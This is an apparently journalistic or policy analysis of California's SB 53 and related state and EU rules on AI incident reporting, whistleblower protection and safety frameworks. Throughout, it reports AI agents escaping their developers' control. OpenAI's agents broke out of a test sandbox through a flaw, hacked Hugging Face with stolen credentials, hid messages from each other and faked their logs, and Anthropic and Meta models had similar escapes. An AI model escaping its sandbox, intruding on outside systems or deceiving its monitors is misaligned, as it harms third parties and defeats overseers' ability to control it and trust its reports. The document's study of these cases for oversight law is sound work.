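This kind of wording works best where a failure is easy to see, as when a model keeps running after someone tries to shut it down. Whether a content mark works is harder to judge because it depends on what people do to the picture. A law could list the alterations that a mark must survive, but the list would become outdated, just as a named test would. If the law only required marks to be "robust", experts would have to argue over each case.

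Monitoring is the hardest of the three cases. When a monitor finds nothing, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may have missed something. A regulator could have testers instruct some agents to misbehave in a closed environment and count how many the monitor catches. That would give officials a detection rate to check, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of.

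## Deadlines for reporting incidents

Detecting that an agent has broken into another company's servers does little for the public unless the developer reports it. California, New York and Illinois have set deadlines for reporting incidents, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept similar ones. California's deadline was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials concluded that it didn't apply to the attack.

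### From the event to the report

A reporting duty involves six steps, and a failure at any of them can make the report late or useless.

| Step | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices odd behaviour | No particular method, though a large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies incidents |
| Discovery | The developer realises that its model was involved | Nothing, but the clock runs from discovery |
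| Classification | The developer decides whether the event fits the legal definition | A report only if one of four definitions applies |
| Clock | The developer prepares the report | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | An official receives it | The Office of Emergency Services, or in the 24-hour cases a suitable authority such as the police |
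| Use | Officials act on it | The office must review the report and may pass it on to other parts of government |

The report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require the developer to name the victim or say whether the attack is ongoing.

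Members of the public can report incidents too. Hugging Face could have told the state about the attack, but it apparently didn't know whose agents were responsible, and the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

### How long developers have

| Rule | Usual deadline | What starts the clock | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 24 hours |
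| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 24 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Covered by the shorter deadlines |

The recipients also differ. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, requires reports to go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires them to go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster.

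Of the three states, California has the loosest rule for when the reporting deadline starts. A developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a "critical safety incident" until its lawyers decide that the event is one. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where a developer that knows the relevant facts can't postpone the deadline by putting off the legal analysis.

The European Code allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It allows more time for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading, while it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. Developers that sign the Code also agree to send updates at least every four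 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

None of these deadlines depends much on how AI works. If developers replaced language models with something completely different, an official could still compare two dates to see whether a report arrived within 72 hours. The definition of an incident is much more likely to become outdated, because its drafters had to anticipate what a model might do.

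### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning an incident of a listed kind with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
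3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Only the definition about deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said reporting is meant to track and address "severe or high-risk events" in good time, but the definitions cover severe events much better than high-risk ones.

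New York's final text repeats all four definitions, so its shorter deadline applies to the same small class of events. Summaries can make these laws sound broader than they are. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as a reportable event in Illinois, but the Illinois General Assembly's text also requires the access to result in death or bodily injury.

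### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

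The models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, adds that, according to METR's investigation, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

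| SB 53 definition | What fits | What is missing or arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | The agents broke into a company that hosts models | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, after evading their developer's control | No known harm on the required scale |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No known injury |
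| Deception | The agents faked logs and hid messages | Arguable whether the test was designed to elicit this, and whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three results seem clear, but the fourth is disputable. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower. It covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. The exclusion would better fit another case KQED describes, from April, in which a researcher dared an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its sandbox and get in touch.

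The remaining question is whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked a company together and hid some of what they were doing from their developer, which could be good evidence that such models might do something much worse. But they were looking for test answers, and nothing they are known to have done came close to killing 50 people. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase has to be to count as material.

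Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". After METR published its report 16 days later, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark, as Mission Local quotes it, deals with the definition about deception. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Only he can seek the law's civil penalties, so the office's view may not be final.

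Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped their testing environments and got into three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either.

### Obsolete, or narrow from the start?

On the day Governor Newsom signed the law, three of the four definitions would not have covered a break-in that appeared harmless, so technical change can't explain the gap. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it.

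Legislators also had broader wording available in the vetoed SB 1047, which covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm in one of several listed ways, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, even if the harm itself hadn't happened.

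The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit both of those descriptions. But OpenAI could have argued that the attack didn't demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which SB 1047 defined in terms of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible but not certain.

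Wiener had been more positive about SB 53 in February, when he recommended it as a national standard, though he thought it too soon to judge how well it worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he told KQED that the law was still strong but that his work on it wasn't done.

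New York's legislature also passed a broad definition of incidents in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It included "alarming behavior from the models themselves", in the words of eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Negotiators then replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York kept its 72-hour deadline but gave up the broader definition, which was probably more valuable than the deadline.

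*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

There is a stronger case that the exclusion for evaluations is out of date. Developers deliberately create situations in which a model might deceive them, and officials would learn little from a report every time one did. In 2025 it was reasonable to assume that such a test would affect nobody outside the company. By the summer of 2026, models under test had broken into real organisations, so an incident could no longer be assumed harmless just because it happened in an evaluation.

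Technical change also made the older gaps matter more. The legislature chose a narrow definition that excluded break-ins without injuries. That exclusion had little effect while models were bad at breaking in, and a larger one once they improved.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from getting around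 internal controls, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The first proposal would directly address the problem of tests, since it applies to models under evaluation. It would also require developers to monitor for incidents, where SB 53 requires very little. But it wouldn't by itself require them to report what they detect. Unless the legislature also changed the four definitions, a developer could watch and record its agents breaking into a company and still not have to report it to the state.

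OpenAI's definition also resembles the company's own latest incident rather closely, a common fault in rules written straight after an accident. It requires a threat to both a third party's security and its confidential information, so an agent that deleted a company's files without reading them or took over a public website might not qualify.

The proposal might also hurt OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said other companies may not have the resources to absorb the costs. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The possible harm to competitors is a good reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the monitoring is unnecessary.

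California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's post (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026), and the four definitions appear to have remained unchanged through December. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws instead asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification. They explained that the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). California lawmakers questioned company executives at another hearing in October (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

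### When the clock starts

All these deadlines depend on somebody finding the incident. In June 2026, an AI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

The developer therefore took at least 32 days to discover the access, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline, but would have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery if it learned of the access on 26 August or later. Neither deadline would have counted the weeks before discovery, so a developer with worse monitoring could have taken even longer to discover the access without breaking the rule.

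The Hugging Face case followed the same pattern over a shorter period. The attack ended on 13 July, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. Counting from 20 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. A tighter deadline would have made no difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection.

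OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. So their report can't establish when OpenAI knew enough to have a reasonable belief that something serious was happening.

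Automated monitoring can also make it unclear when a developer discovered an incident. Suppose a monitoring model flags an attack on Monday, but nobody reads the alert until Friday. The developer could argue that it discovered the attack on Friday, but a regulator could count the model's alert as discovery. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act settles this, and the question will come up more often as developers hand more of their security work to AI.

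American rules on health records offer one solution by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't gain time by ignoring its alerts. Officials would have to judge what counts as reasonable diligence. That standard would change as monitoring improved, without the legislature having to rewrite the rule.

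### Fifteen days for an attack that takes hours

Reporting deadlines are a poor way to stop an attack in progress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few hours, so even a 24-hour deadline, let alone a 15-day one, might have expired after the attack was over.

Incident reports can help officials warn other possible victims. A report within three days is much more useful for this than one within 15, because if an agent has found a flaw in widely used software, other agents or human hackers may find it too. A report after 15 days may still be good enough for learning how the incident happened, and it will probably contain fewer mistakes. A law can get both speed and accuracy by letting developers send a brief first report and amend it later, as California and New York do.

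California's 24-hour rule looks like the answer to fast-moving incidents, but it has two limits. It applies only to danger to life or of serious physical injury, so an attack spreading through hundreds of companies' accounts would normally get the 15-day deadline, if it qualified at all. The event must also already be a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent is about to disable a hospital's ventilators, but the agent hasn't hurt anyone or deceived the developer. The incident definitions don't apply yet, so neither does the 24-hour deadline. (The developer would presumably call the hospital anyway.)

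Technical change has left the 15-day deadline clear and enforceable but made it less useful, because agents can now do more damage in 15 days than the models of 2024 could.

### Other ways to define an incident

Legislators can base the duty to report on harm, a list of events, near misses, or a judgement about importance, and each choice produces different false alarms.

| Trigger | Example | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Likely false alarms |
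|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A model causes an injury | No | Few, mainly where the model's role is unclear |
| Listed events | A model enters an outside system without permission | Yes | Trivial cases that match the list |
| Near misses | A model tries to leave its sandbox but fails | Yes, and probably earlier attempts too | Very many |
| Materiality | An event significantly increases the risk of catastrophe | Arguable | Reports that cautious lawyers file just in case |

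A trigger based on harm is the least likely to need rewriting, because injury and death mean the same thing whatever technology causes them. But officials trying to prevent catastrophes can't wait for them to happen, so they need to hear about the smaller events that come first.

Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, and those who report within ten days can generally avoid penalties for unintentional violations. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*.

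The difficulty with AI is volume. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and try something unauthorised once in every 100,000:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 near misses a day

That makes 1,500 reports from one company over 15 days. Most would involve something like an agent opening the wrong folder. A monthly summary of near misses, with full reports only for new or serious kinds, would be easier to handle. Developers would also need some protection from penalties, or they would have a reason not to look for near misses.

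Materiality is the most flexible trigger, but it leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they decide that it is material. Some companies responded by also filing incidents they hadn't found to be material, and in 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different part of the form for those. With SB 53's definition about deception, the risk is underreporting, since a developer can decide that the increase in catastrophic risk wasn't material and not report the incident.

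A list of reportable events can last if it describes effects on the outside world. For example, a law could require developers to report any case in which their AI system enters someone else's computer system without permission, including during a test. That would cover the incidents at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. The requirement doesn't mention sandboxes, agents or training methods, so it should still make sense if those disappear. It wouldn't cover a model sabotaging its own developer, so a legislature would need to list that separately.

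### Lessons from data breaches

Since July 2003, California has required businesses to tell people when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes this has happened. The legislature has kept this basic duty but repeatedly widened the definition of personal information.

| In force from | What the definition covered or added |
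|---|---|
| July 2003 | A name together with a social security number, a driving licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with its access code |
| 2008 | Medical and health insurance information |
| 2014 | A username or email address with its password or security answer |
| 2016 | Data from automatic licence-plate readers |
| 2020 | Biometric data, and passport, tax and military identity numbers |
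| 2022 | Genetic data |

The deadline lasted longer, until the end of 2025. It required businesses to notify people "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Since January 2026 they have generally had 30 days. The legislature could have set a 30-day limit in 2003, so the change had little to do with new technology.

The duty also did some good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent on average. That effect is modest, but all 50 states adopted such laws, so it could help many people.

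This history suggests that a reporting duty can outlast its definitions, but the corrections were slow. People had online passwords long before 2003, yet the law didn't cover passwords until 2014. In frontier AI, an 11-year delay would span many generations of models.

The breach law also started with a much broader trigger than SB 53's. A business has to send notices as soon as it reasonably believes that someone has taken the data, even if no customer has lost money. If the legislature had written that trigger the way it wrote most of SB 53's definitions, a business could have kept a theft secret until a customer lost money.

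Breach notices also gave legislators evidence about what to change. Businesses send the notices to the people affected. Since 2012, when a breach affects more than 500 Californians, they have had to send a sample to the attorney general, who publishes it. But incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, and no public count shows how many developers have filed. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

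California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it won't count attacks like the one on Hugging Face if the office keeps treating them as below the threshold. The state's yearly review of definitions also leaves out the incident definitions. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For now, when an incident falls outside the definitions, lawmakers have to learn about it from journalists, victims or companies that choose to disclose it.

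## Whistleblower protections

Officials can also learn about dangers from a developer's staff, who may notice them long before an incident. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some staff who report such dangers.

### How the protection works

Suppose a security engineer at a large developer thinks a new model could escape its test environment and attack the power grid. Her manager disagrees, and she considers telling the state. Under the California Legislature's text, three things decide whether she is protected:

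- **Her job.** She must be a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **Her belief.** She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right.
- **The recipient.** She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

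If a covered employee meets these conditions, the developer may not punish her for speaking or use a contract or company policy to stop her. It must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or by writing to them every year.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Anyone who makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any that accuse them. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has no retaliation claim under the chapter if the company identifies and punishes them.

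If the developer fires the engineer and she sues, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps her a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A court can also grant her temporary relief that stays in effect during an appeal.

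Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a violation of the law to the government. SB 53 made that law more useful by placing new duties on developers. For example, the general law now protects any employee who tells the attorney general that a large developer has made a materially false statement about its safety framework.

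| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected by the general law | Usually not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected by either law | Not protected by either law |

### Which dangers it can reach

Most of these protections depend on employment law, and terms such as "employee", "retaliation" and "reasonable cause" mean the same thing however developers build their models. The chapter also doesn't list the technical faults that staff can report. Before July 2026, an OpenAI employee might have noticed that the service supplying software to the company's sandbox could let agents escape. A covered employee could have reported that flaw if she reasonably believed it created a catastrophic danger, even though no legislator in 2025 could have named it.

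That last condition requires that the danger involve mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in a single incident, and that the model cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large, and deaths spread over several incidents. The protection can therefore cover causes that nobody foresaw, but only if they lead to one of the outcomes that legislators had in mind.

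Technical change may have widened what this definition covers. A cyberattack can qualify if an agent plans and carries it out alone, but not if a person directs each step. As agents become more independent, employees should be able to report more of the dangers that agents create.

### The technical assumptions that remain

The definition of a critical safety incident determines which employees are covered by the protection for warning about catastrophic danger. The Labor Code's definition is slightly wider than the one for incident reports, because it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to property damage or loss, as well as injury. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Under either reading, an engineer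 who designs training tasks for agents might not qualify, even if she is the first to see an agent learning to cheat.

The chapter's choice of models is better because it covers dangers from foundation models, which the statute defines as general-purpose models trained on broad data. The definition sets no minimum amount of computing power, so a covered employee at OpenAI could report a danger from a small distilled model even if the rules on frameworks and incident reports don't apply to that model.

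But the chapter binds only developers above the compute threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Developers don't have to publish how much compute they use, so an employee elsewhere might not know whether the chapter protected her until she was in a dispute.

The chapter's protections also depend on a person seeing the danger. Evidence on this is lacking, so what follows is inference. If AI systems run the experiments, read the logs and check each other's work, fewer employees will come across anything to report. Because an AI system is not an employee, a developer could ignore its warning or switch the system off without breaking the chapter's rules. Employees also can't report what AI agents write if nobody reads it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police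 themselves*, argues that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching agents colluding.

Whistleblowers would also be easier to identify. The Institute for Law & AI already expects companies to be able to identify many internal whistleblowers, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. An anonymous report about a project with 40 workers could have come from any of them, but if AI did most of the work and four people supervised it, the company would have only four people to suspect.

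However, good AI tools could also let one employee search millions of log entries and find a danger that a whole team searching by hand would have missed. She could do this only if the developer let her see the logs.

### Narrow from the start

SB 53 began with much wider protections. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier draft as covering employees and contractors of large developers. According to Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Federal laws for aviation, railways and the car industry already protected contractors and covered hazards that broke no law. The legislature could have copied them,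 so the narrower coverage wasn't a result of the technology being new.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that developers wanted to keep their trade secrets safe. Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, but the chapter protects only disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts the resulting reports from California's public records law. Letting contractors use the same channels would probably expose few secrets to competitors.

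Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone gets hurt, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. The San Francisco Public Press describes the law as leaving employees unprotected before harm occurs, apart from those who predict a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but this common criticism goes too far. It seems to confuse the definition of who is covered with the definition of what they can report.

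The chapter leaves a gap in protection for warnings about smaller harms. Suppose a covered employee expects her company to lose control of a model in a way that might injure three people. Managing that risk is her job, but the chapter doesn't protect her for warning about it unless the company has also violated SB 53.

The penalties are also weak. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but opinions differ on how much. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds the remedies unclear and notes that companies can still require arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg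 Traurig, argues that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside non-profits that examined it.

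The three researchers deny wrongdoing. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", and Korbak said OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. They warned in a public letter that their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described but doesn't say what it was. The company says it does not fire people for raising concerns.

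Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Whether SB 53 would treat the three fired employees as whistleblowers depends on which conversations led to the firing. All three worked on safety, so they were plausibly covered employees. They also say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. If they told a manager, and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, SB 53 would protect them for that conversation. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled information.

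The chapter doesn't protect talking to METR, because an outside evaluator is neither an official nor a colleague. It doesn't protect the letter posted on X either. Neither KJZZ nor ABC News mentions a lawsuit or a report to the attorney general, so the dispute may never test the law.

Whistleblower protections already covered few people in 2025, and this matters more now that outsiders do more of the safety work. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give some METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. These evaluators may see dangers that few employees see, but they work for METR. The Institute for Law & AI says that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers against retaliation. Greenberg Traurig notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, so a court might protect some of these evaluators.

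Other disputes in 2026 involved concerns that SB 53 doesn't cover. In January OpenAI reportedly fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In February the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and criticised its advertising strategy in a newspaper essay (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). These concerns can be serious, but they are unlikely to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

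Employees also need reason to think that a report will lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI worried that the attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene when a danger broke no law. But on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he relied on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and alleged that OpenAI had created a public nuisance. It is unclear whether information from staff played any part. If the courts accept his argument, an employee's warning could lead to a case even when the developer has fully complied with SB 53.

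### Broader protections elsewhere

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security | Still a bill in August |
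| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff and others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | In force; its application to the AI Act was due to start on 2 August 2026 |

New York's general whistleblower law protects these employees without a new definition of AI risk. It covers significant harm to even one person and has no compute threshold that could go out of date.

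The federal bill would apply a similar standard nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate for whistleblowers, think this standard suits AI because many of its worst risks aren't illegal yet. They note that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. Someone who noticed the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox would have a much easier case under this wording, since she wouldn't have to estimate whether an escape could kill more than 50 people. The bill would also bar companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into arbitration.

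The EU directive mainly protects people who report breaches of law. These could include failing to deal with a hazard that nobody foresaw, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for reports under the Act in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

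Federal law could also weaken California's protections without mentioning whistleblowers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Without those duties, employees would have fewer violations to report, even if the Labor Code chapter survived.

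### What happened in finance

The attorney general's first summary of staff reports under SB 53 isn't due until January 2027, so the best evidence on whether such protections work comes from older laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of listed companies who report fraud since 2002, when Congress passed it after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections were hard to use. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years, only 3.6 per cent of employees who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage, and 6.5 per cent won on appeal. It attributed this partly to officials who read the law's boundaries too strictly. California's SB 53 defines a covered employee vaguely, so it could be read too strictly as well, even though it puts a similar burden of proof on the employer.

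The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards for whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 financial year and nearly 25,000 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, but even without those the number more than tripled. Many recent tips concern cryptocurrencies, which the Act does not mention.

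Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The two groups may also differ in other ways that affect reporting.

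SB 53 offers no reward, and adding one at the same percentages wouldn't change much. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would come to $300,000. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting dangers to officials, but it doesn't ban promises to avoid public criticism. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the law also doesn't address companies taking back equity.

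## Published safety frameworks, documentation and audits

Employees can report that their company broke a commitment only if it has made one. SB 53 forces large developers to make commitments by requiring each of them to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

### What a framework has to cover

The California Legislature lists ten topics. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

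1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting capability thresholds, and assessing whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. choosing safeguards on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
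6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. organising itself so that staff carry all of this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

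The developer must review the framework at least once a year, update it where appropriate, and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

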